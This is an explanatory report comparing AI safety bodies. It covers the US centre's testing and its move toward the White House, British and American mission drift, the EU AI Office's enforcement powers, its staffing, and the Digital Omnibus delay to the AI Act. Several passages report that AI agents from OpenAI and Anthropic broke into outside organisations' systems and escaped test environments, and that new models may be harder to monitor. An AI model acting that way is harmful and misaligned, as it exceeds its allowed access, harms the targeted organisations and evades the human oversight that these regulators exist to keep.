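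The centre may well be testing more than it publishes. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to develop a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the centre has a role in this testing. But the framework was still secret in September, a month after the White House completed it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the centre tests American models for loss of control or only for help with weapons and cyberattacks.

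The centre could also lose part of its role to the security agencies. A bill introduced in November 2026 would require testing before release, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that companies would have to give the NSA access. The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

### Closer to the centre of government

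Both bodies moved closer to their heads of government in 2026. In September the British government made Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October the White House planned to bring in three senior officials from the American centre, who would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. An official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, according to CNA.

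Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. But the test reports had already stopped by August, so the October plan cannot have stopped them. The two White House officials had been invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so their influence is a possible explanation, though nobody has shown that they ordered the reports to stop.

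### Did the two governments abandon safety?

In 2025, many observers thought the priorities of the British and American institutes were changing. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported experts' fears that the British government was moving from safety to national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the paper he was "deeply concerned". Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming of the American institute marked a change from public accountability and reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

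Others saw continuity. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie quotes a description of the American change as the "core mission under a new name". On this reading, security language protected the technical work, because a minister who wants to cut "AI safety" may still pay for tests of cyberattack and biological weapons risks, and the same evaluators, computers and access agreements can then be used for other tests.

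For Britain, the second reading fits the evidence much better. The institute has more staff than at its founding, it funds research on control, and its directors warn the prime minister about accidents not caused by an enemy. The critics were right about bias, which matters to people whom automated systems treat unfairly. But the institute had done little on bias before, so narrowing its mandate changed its work only slightly, and "mission drift" is too strong a term for that change.

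The evidence for continuity is more mixed in the United States. The guidance on control incidents and the work on evaluation methods both suggest continuity. But the mandate changed far more than the British one did, and the centre received new tasks without a larger budget. The end of the published model reports is also a serious change.

It is harder to tell whether US CAISI's actual work has drifted, because the government has not published how many CAISI staff test American models for safety, how many assess foreign competitors and how many help companies. Weak leadership and low funding have mainly reduced its capacity.

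### Two patterns to look for elsewhere

In the British pattern, the government narrows the safety body's mission to security. It drops harms such as bias from the stated aims, adds crime or national security, and brings the body closer to the police, defence or intelligence services. Research on loss of control can continue, and other offices promote the country's AI industry. In another country, the sign of this pattern would be the disappearance of social harms from both the body's mandate and its published work.

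The American pattern combines security with the promotion of national industry. To fit it, the safety body itself must assess foreign competitors, speak for domestic companies or resist other countries' rules. The EU AI Office and the Japanese institute had economic aims from the start, so only a new task of this kind or a clear shift of staff and money would count as a change toward the American pattern. A government that promotes its AI companies through a separate office, as Britain does, fits only the British pattern.

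## The EU AI Office: from new department to enforcer

The EU AI Office spent its first two years hiring staff, writing guidance and talking to AI companies. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents from those companies, test their models and require changes, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them. The Commission had planned the Office's role as an enforcer from the start, so the new powers required no change to its name or founding text.

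### A department with two purposes

In January 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, placed the Office inside its department for digital policy and made it follow that department's yearly management plan. The decision provided little new money for staff. Officials would come from elsewhere in the department, and an existing EU technology programme would fund the pay of other employees.

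In the preamble, the Commission calls the AI Act one of several measures with a "twin objective of promoting the uptake of AI and of addressing the risks" of certain uses. Article 2 of the decision then gives the Office two sets of tasks:

- It has a list of tasks "for the purposes of implementing and enforcing" the AI Act, such as building tests for the most capable models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating breaches.
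- It also has "additional tasks", one of which is to "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems", partly by working with start-ups.

The word "additional" suggests that the Commission put enforcement first. But the decision has no rule for conflicts between the two aims, for example when a start-up the Office supports breaks the law it enforces. *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (Munch, 2024), an early outside account, described the Office as part of an effort both to foster AI and to protect the public interest.

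The Commission announced the AI Office's internal structure in May 2024, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) and EUbusiness reported. It later added a sixth unit, for health and life sciences. The Commission's *European AI Office* also lists two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs.

| Unit | Main work |
|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Helps countries apply the Act in the same way, investigates breaches and works on sanctions |
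| AI Safety | Identifies systemic risks in the most capable models and looks for ways to reduce them |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funds research and helps developers build models into products |
| AI for Societal Good | Works with other countries on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Oversees the EU's AI strategy and encourages companies to use AI |
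| AI in Health and Life Science | Deals with AI in medicine and biology |

### The duties of 2025 and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Companies that released a new GPAI model in the EU had to comply from 2 August 2025. Those with older models have until 2 August 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), a reprint of a Commission press release. The Commission said the Office would spend the first year helping companies comply, EUbusiness reported.

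Every GPAI provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and keep the models safe and secure. The press release sets the threshold for this category at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform during training. A chip performing a million billion of them per second would take more than 300 years to reach it. The threshold measures the size of the training run, which is only an indirect measure of how dangerous the model is.

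The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a broad set of systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The EU's list still covers manipulation and, through fundamental rights, at least some kinds of discrimination, whereas the British government's 2025 announcement excluded bias and left out manipulation. The Commission could not quietly drop these subjects, because the Office's work rests on a law.

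The law does not specify how a company should manage such risks, and the GPAI Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025) from the IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator. Guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover followed on 18 July.

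Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the member states accept it as a way to show compliance, and they promise signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed. The Trump administration was increasingly critical of the EU's digital rules in general.

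### The powers since August 2026

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the rules on GPAI models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National regulators can ask the Commission to act, but they cannot open their own case against a model's developer under these rules.

An investigation would normally begin with a request for information under Article 91. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company must provide and by when, and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The Commission can ask for documents and anything else it needs to check the company's compliance.

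If a developer's answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. This may be its most important power, because it no longer has to rely on the developer's claims about what a model can do. The British institute tests more models, but only with the developers' agreement.

The Commission can then require the company to correct the problem or reduce the risk and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments, gave the Office more AI systems to supervise and delayed other parts of the Act. The delay did not directly affect these enforcement powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

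Anthropic's Mythos model shows why compulsory access matters. In spring 2026 the Commission could not yet demand access to it. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides were still discussing in June how to arrange this securely. Since August the Commission has been able to compel a company in that position to cooperate.

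Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a GPAI provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The limit would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €400 million, because 3 per cent of that is only €12 million. The Commission can also impose fines up to the same limit on a provider that ignores a request for information or obstructs an evaluation.

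Transformer wrongly gives 7 per cent as the ceiling for these rules. The limit of €35 million or 7 per cent applies to practices that the Act bans, such as some AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* correctly treats it as the top of a range that depends on the type of violation. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) gives €15 million or 3 per cent for the separate rules on labelling AI-generated content.

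### The requests of 29 August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, less than four weeks after its powers took effect. According to the account on Mondaq, the requests went to two groups of companies.

The Office asked the first group about safety and security: how the companies protected their models, whether independent outsiders evaluated the models and how the companies monitored them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

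The second group was more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. They had to provide the summaries and explain how they complied with EU copyright law. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* had already reported in January 2026 that several major developers seemed slow to disclose such information.

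Other reports, such as Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, apply the figure of over 30 companies to the requests on both subjects. The Mondaq version is more convincing because it gives the criteria for placing a company in the larger group. It also fits the law better, since the main safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which few companies make. But it is a law firm's account, so a list from the Commission would be better evidence.

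Although the EU questioned more than 30 AI companies, most of the known requests concerned copyright and transparency. These are part of the Office's job but have little to do with accidents or weapons. The remaining requests are better evidence that the Office used its new powers for safety work.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about the summer's break-ins by their agents at outside organisations before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express. One official said the Commission might "follow up more formally".

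It did so within weeks or months, depending on which letters one counts. In October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on a Euronews report, adds that the Office sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

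Virkkunen's description closely matches the safety questions of 29 August, so she may have been talking about the same requests. Kurs' *More than 30 AI companies were covered* noted that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 30-odd recipients. If the Mondaq account is right, they probably were not, because the recipients had avoided informal talks and these two companies were already talking to the Commission.

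In November the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur on what it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened, and where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response;
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports claimed.

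Little of this concerns hostile states or criminals. The monitoring question is about human control, because a developer that cannot follow what a model is doing may not notice in time that it has gone wrong.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the break-ins. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of models that escape from a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed. The main difficulty is that these duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market. If a model exists only in a laboratory in California, its developer can argue that the rules do not apply to it yet, even if the model attacks a server in Europe.

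The argument is weaker if the company already sells the model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was offering Sol in the EU at the time, it had to manage Sol's risks, and an escape during a test would be evidence of how well it did so.

This dispute matters less now than it will later. The Commission needs only a connection to the duties it is checking to request information, but it would have to establish an intentional or negligent breach to fine a company, and lawyers would argue seriously about the Act's reach at that stage.

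### How many people work at the Office

The Commission took about two years longer than planned to staff the Office. In May 2024 it said that the Office would have more than 140 employees when it began work that June. A year later the Office had 100, according to Euronews (2025), and the new aim was 140 by the end of 2025. By that autumn it had more than 125, Transformer reported, with plans to add another 35 by the end of the year. By June 2026 it had more than 140, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

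Other sources give smaller staff numbers, some of which differ only because they count different people. Stan gives 36 for an "evaluation unit", although no unit has that name. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives about 60 for the whole Office, which is probably an early headcount because the Office already had 100 people by May 2025.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 | Unclear | Probably an early count of the whole Office |
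| 145 | July 2026 | The whole Office, according to a Commission official whom Soares quotes |
| 34 | July 2026 | The Regulation and Compliance unit, from the same official |
| 38 | July 2026 | The AI Safety unit, from the same official |
| More than 40 | June 2026 | The AI Safety unit, in Virkkunen's reply |
| 36 | July 2026 | Most likely the AI Safety unit, in Stan |
| 38 more | 2027 | Extra posts that the Commission has proposed |

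The small differences in the figures for the AI Safety unit may come from departures or from different ways of counting. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU was already expanding the Office by 38 people, but Soares makes clear that this was a proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The match between this number and the size of the AI Safety unit is a coincidence.

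The Office also gets outside help. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity. In an online guide to the Act, the Commission mentions a tender for technical assistance on AI safety, part of which covers tests of AI agents. The number of employees therefore understates how much testing the Office can arrange, though its staff still have to choose the tests and judge the results.

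### The balance between enforcement and promotion

The two units that deal most directly with the Act and with systemic risks had 72 of the Office's 145 staff in July 2026, or about half. There seems to be no similar breakdown for 2024, so we can't tell whether their share has risen. But Transformer names the researcher Jan Brauner as the AI Safety unit's first employee, and the unit later grew to about 40 people. That growth would be surprising if the Office were giving up safety for competitiveness.

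The Office's work on promoting AI, which was already one of its tasks, also grew. The Commission launched its AI Continent action plan in April 2025 and its Apply AI Strategy in October, both of which aim to make European industry more competitive. On its web page, the Office presents them as ways it supports innovators.

In summer 2026 the Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the safety and control of AI systems, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The European Commission says he will support scientific work on "innovation and adoption" as well as on testing and evaluation, so his role covers both promotion and safety. The appointment probably favours safety, because a specialist in control would be an odd choice for a post mainly about promotion.

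Uuk reports that in a presentation to the Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026, the Office gave updates on enforcement and innovation, then reviewed recent AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Automating AI research is closely connected with loss of control, because AI systems that do research could improve other AI systems faster than people can check them.

On this evidence, the Office differs from the British pattern because it must still police manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. The clearest change in its work since 2024 has been toward enforcing safety rules against companies, which also sets it apart from the American pattern.

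### Is the Office too small and too cautious?

Many of the Office's critics want it to do more of what it already does. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, argued in the European Business Review that its compliance and safety units alone should have more than 200 staff, about three times what they have now. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030. Even if the Commission got all 38 extra posts and gave them all to the compliance and safety units, those units would have 110 people.

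Such targets are partly a matter of judgement, and Voss and Pour Demain both want stronger enforcement, but the Office's slow hiring supports their case. According to Transformer, hiring was slow partly because salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants also had to be EU citizens, and recruitment took months, during which some candidates took other jobs. In autumn 2025 the AI Safety unit still had no head, and the post that Abate eventually took had been open since 2024.

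The British institute, which has no law to enforce, had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It can hire people of nearly any nationality and pay more than the usual civil service rates. Some of the Office's employees left to join it. Comparing total staff is a little unfair because the institute concentrates on advanced AI, while half the Office does other work. Counting only people who study the most capable models, the British team is still more than twice as large as the AI Safety unit.

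Asked about capacity, Virkkunen said that most of the AI Safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission also acknowledged the need for more people when it proposed the 38 posts so that the Office could "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks".

Other critics think the Office is too timid. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July 2026 that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "has been silence". Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Office to focus on the few developers of the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible accident yet.

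A Commission official said that the Office would keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies. The Office was already in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic when the Digital SME Alliance complained of silence, and it sent formal requests within a month of getting the power to do so, which suggests that it was willing to enforce the law. Virkkunen later said that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules.

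Pour Demain, two other organisations and several researchers made a more serious criticism in an open letter that Uuk summarised in November. They argued that the Office still relies on companies' own declarations for the Act's most demanding duties. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

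The critics have a point about evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic risk a fine if they give false answers, but even their honest answers may be incomplete, because they may not fully understand why their own agents broke out. If the Office tested the models itself, it might learn something the companies don't know. In late November 2026 the Commission was still gathering information, and it was too early to call it timid. If it still has not evaluated a model well after Touzet's six months end in early February 2027, the charge of timidity will be much harder to answer.

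## The EU Digital Omnibus and the campaign to delay the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act, entered into force six days before the AI Office gained its powers over GPAI models. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. These systems can seriously affect people's safety or rights, and include software that ranks job applicants and the AI in some medical devices. The amendment left the duties of GPAI developers in place and put the Office in charge of many more AI products. Many European companies had wanted a longer delay that also covered GPAI models.

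### From the Draghi report to "stop the clock"

*The future of European competitiveness*, published in September 2024, gave weight to the argument that EU technology law holds European companies back. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, wrote the report at the European Commission's request. He traced much of Europe's lag behind the United States to its weak technology sector, and argued that EU rules made it harder for innovative companies to grow. One of his examples was the AI Act's extra duties for GPAI models above a threshold of computing power. The report covered the whole economy and AI law was a small part of it, but people who wanted a lighter AI Act could now cite Draghi instead of an American technology company.

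The Commission then set targets to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent for all businesses and 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones by 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

In EU lawmaking, to "stop the clock" means to pass a short law that postpones the dates in an existing one. The EU had already done this with rules on how companies check and report their effects on people and the environment. A Polish government paper suggested doing the same with the AI Act, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic asked for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

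On 3 July 2025 the heads of large European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, sent the Commission an open letter. SpaceDaily counts 46 signatories, while Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act* counts 49. Silicon Canals reported that the signatories belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 120 industrial leaders and AI innovators. They warned that complex rules would stop European industry from using AI "at the scale required by global competition".

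The signatories wanted a two-year pause on both the GPAI duties due in August 2025 and the high-risk duties due in August 2026, according to The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. Their interests probably differed. Mistral develops GPAI models, so a pause would have postponed duties it was about to face. An airline such as Lufthansa mainly uses AI, so it had more to gain from a delay to the high-risk rules.

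Alphabet and Meta had also urged the Commission to delay the Act by years, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, and the Trump administration was publicly attacking the rules. After the letter from European company bosses, the Commission could no longer treat the campaign as foreign. Until then, most of the lobbying had come from large American companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

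In a September 2025 speech, Draghi said that the first parts of the Act had taken effect without major complications. He proposed pausing only the high-risk rules, which was less than the companies had asked for.

### The refusal of July and the proposal of November

The Commission rejected the companies' request within a day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July, as quoted in Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025).

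The refusal left room for a delay. In June the Commission had said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised “grace period”* reported that the Commission was refusing a general grace period "at this stage". The GPAI duties started on time in August, but the Commission held its position on the high-risk rules for less than five months.

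On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), a file from Estonia's Government Office (Riigikantselei), reproduces the proposal. The Commission gave two main reasons. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities and testing bodies meant to check those systems.

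Standards matter because the AI Act's requirements are general. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, but a company that makes recruitment software needs to know which tests to run and what results are good enough. European standards bodies write those details. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the legal requirement the standard covers. Without one, the company has to work out its own tests, and a regulator may later disagree with them.

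This is a good reason for some delay, and companies were not to blame for the late standards. National governments were partly to blame for the other problem, because they had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The Commission estimated that the AI amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million. The Estonian summary puts the savings from the whole package, which also covers data protection and cybersecurity, at €5 billion by 2029. If both estimates count the same kinds of cost over the same period, the AI amendments account for less than a tenth of the savings.

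### The old and new dates

EU lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the rest of the package and hurried them through, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They wanted the new deadlines in force before 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk rules would otherwise have applied. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. The Council and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May, Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

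The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July. The table compares its dates with the original ones.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
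| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | No such bans | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for new GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to start once the standards or other support were ready, and by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) pointed out that this uncertain timing could complicate matters. Parliament and the Council made the latest dates fixed. Companies can now plan, but the rules will start on those dates even if the standards arrive early or are late again, unless the EU passes another delay.

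The new schedule still leaves little time to prepare the guidance. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring high-risk systems after their sale, only three months before the first deadline. Other preparation is further ahead. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on the AI Office's template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, a duty that now starts in December 2027.

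### The new bans

Parliament and the Council added the bans on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the Commission's proposal during the negotiations. The ban on intimate imagery covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, including images from "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked.

A company may not sell or offer an AI system made to produce such material, or a general image generator if the material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A generator with good filters can stay on the market even if someone occasionally gets past them, as long as the company corrects the misuse it learns about. Users break the ban only if they use a system with the aim of making the material.

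The EU responded to this problem by banning certain products, and the AI Office will enforce the ban against some of their makers. The British government instead gave the problem to its institute's criminal misuse team.

### GPAI enforcement stayed on schedule

The campaign failed to delay the duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces the original Article 113 of the AI Act, which sets the Act's starting dates. The Omnibus amended other parts of that article but did not change the date for GPAI models, and enforcement began on time.

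Lawmakers probably left GPAI models out of the delay because the argument about missing standards no longer applied to them. When the executives wrote their letter, the Commission had not yet published the GPAI Code of Practice, and developers could fairly complain that they did not know how to comply. The Commission released the code a week later, but the high-risk rules still had nothing comparable.

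The Omnibus removed one power connected with GPAI models, the Commission's power to give the code general validity across the EU through an implementing act (a binding measure adopted under an existing law). This is a minor loss because the Act binds developers either way.

### What the amended Article 75 gave the AI Office

The AI Act distinguishes a GPAI model from the systems that companies build on it, such as chatbots. The original Article 75, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024), already let the AI Office supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and the model, but it did not make the Office the only supervisor.

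Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had sole responsibility for two groups of systems:

- systems built on a GPAI model by the model's own developer, or by another company in the same corporate group;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that qualify as one. EU law uses these terms for services with at least 45 million users a month in the EU.

Suppose a developer runs a chatbot on its own model, and an unrelated retailer builds a shopping assistant on the same model. The AI Office supervises the chatbot and the model, while a national authority supervises the shopping assistant. If a very large search engine includes the assistant in its results, the Office supervises it there.

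As an exception, national authorities remain responsible for some systems built on a company's own model. These are systems used in medical devices and other products covered by EU safety rules, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice. National authorities also remain responsible for certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

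The Commission had wanted to define the Office's new powers later, in implementing acts, but Parliament and the Council wrote most of them into the law. The Office can order a company to give access to its systems and keep relevant data. Its staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms during an inspection. The Office can also accept a company's promises to change and make them legally binding.

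A company that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be almost €1.4 million a day. The Office can recover the full cost of enforcement from companies that break the rules. National authorities can ask the Office to investigate a system under its supervision, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will act.

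The amendment that gave the Office these powers also postponed many of the duties they were meant to enforce. Most of the Act's detailed duties for AI systems apply to high-risk systems, and the first of those duties start only in December 2027. Until then, the Office can mainly enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules against the systems it supervises.

### Deregulation or timetable repair?

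When the Commission published its package in November 2025, business associations welcomed it and consumer advocates warned of a data protection rollback, according to Table.Media's *Omnibus package on AI and data* (2025). Their warning mainly concerned the proposed changes to data law, which were still under negotiation when the AI amendments passed. Critics made a similar charge about the AI part, calling it deregulation under pressure from lobbyists.

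The order of events supports them. Companies asked for a delay in July 2025, the Commission refused, and by November it was proposing much of what they wanted for high-risk systems. It presented simplification as a way to strengthen European competitiveness. It did no impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no options worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept for a delay of up to 16 months, which the Commission could have compared with a shorter delay or with a delay for only those duties that depended on standards.

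But the Commission had said before the letter that it might pause the rules if the standards were late, and they were late. That is enough to explain why the Commission proposed a delay, though the campaign may have made the delay longer or more likely.

Defenders of the Omnibus saw it as a way of fixing the timetable. The law firm Kennedys argued in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal changed only timing and procedure, not the categories of AI systems or the substantive duties. This was a fair description of the delay, but less so of the whole proposal, because the Commission also wanted to end companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI and to stop requiring public registration of some systems used in high-risk areas.

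Kennedys' description fits the final law even less well. Parliament and the Council softened both of those changes. Companies must still support their employees' understanding of AI, though no longer to a particular level, and they must still register the systems, though with less information. But the European Union also made changes that late standards cannot explain:

- AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Fewer products will therefore be high-risk.
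- Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission has to write matching requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

The machinery change will reduce protection only if the Commission writes weaker requirements than the ones it replaces, which the law forbids. The narrower definition of a safety component is more clearly deregulation, though it mostly affects products whose failure would not hurt anyone.

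The delay also exempts more high-risk systems from the rules, because a system already on the market when the rules start does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a medical device in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original dates, the same device would have had to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but other systems have no final deadline. The effect will be smaller for software that companies redesign often.

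The Omnibus mainly fixed the timetable for high-risk systems, though it also included some real deregulation. The charge of deregulation is much weaker for frontier models, because their developers still have the same safety duties on the same dates, even though the signatories of July 2025 had asked for a pause. The Omnibus's defenders are also right that it centralised enforcement, but the AI Office took over its new cases from national authorities, so whether enforcement becomes stronger depends on how well the Office handles them.

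### What changed for the AI Office itself

Most of the Omnibus concerns the EU's policy toward companies rather than the mandate of its safety body. The table applies the eight indicators only to the Office.

| Indicator | Effect of the Omnibus on the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Name | None |
| Legal or founding text | The decision of January 2024 is the same, but the amended AI Act adds new supervisory tasks |
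| List of risks covered | Systemic risks are the same; the Office also enforces the new bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material |
| Published outputs by subject | Too early to judge |
| Staff and budget by function | The Commission estimated a need for 53 full-time posts; the law promises "adequate resources" but gives no number |
| Legal powers and access to models | A clear increase, mainly over AI systems |
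| Reporting line and partner ministries | None |
| Treatment of unwelcome findings | The Office must publish its decisions against providers of AI systems, with the companies' names |

The biggest change is to the Office's legal powers, and it makes the Office more of a regulator. The duty to publish decisions also makes it harder for the Office to settle a case quietly. But this duty covers only the AI systems under Article 75 and does not require the Office to publish its tests of frontier models.

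The Omnibus also allows the Office to support industry by setting up an EU-level regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop and test new AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. Small companies get priority. The Commission planned to open the sandbox from 2028, so the sandbox has not yet taken staff from other work. Supporting innovation was already one of the Office's tasks under its founding text, so the sandbox is weak evidence of mission drift.

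Staffing is the bigger concern for the Office's work on frontier models. In Riigikantselei's copy of the proposal, the Commission estimated that it would need 53 posts, 15 of which it expected to fill by moving existing employees. The remaining 38 are almost certainly the 38 extra posts that it later requested for 2027. The Commission calculated that it needed these posts to supervise AI systems and run the sandbox. If the new employees do only that work, the AI Safety unit will still have about 40 people to deal with the most capable models.

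## Japan: a safety institute inside a policy of AI promotion

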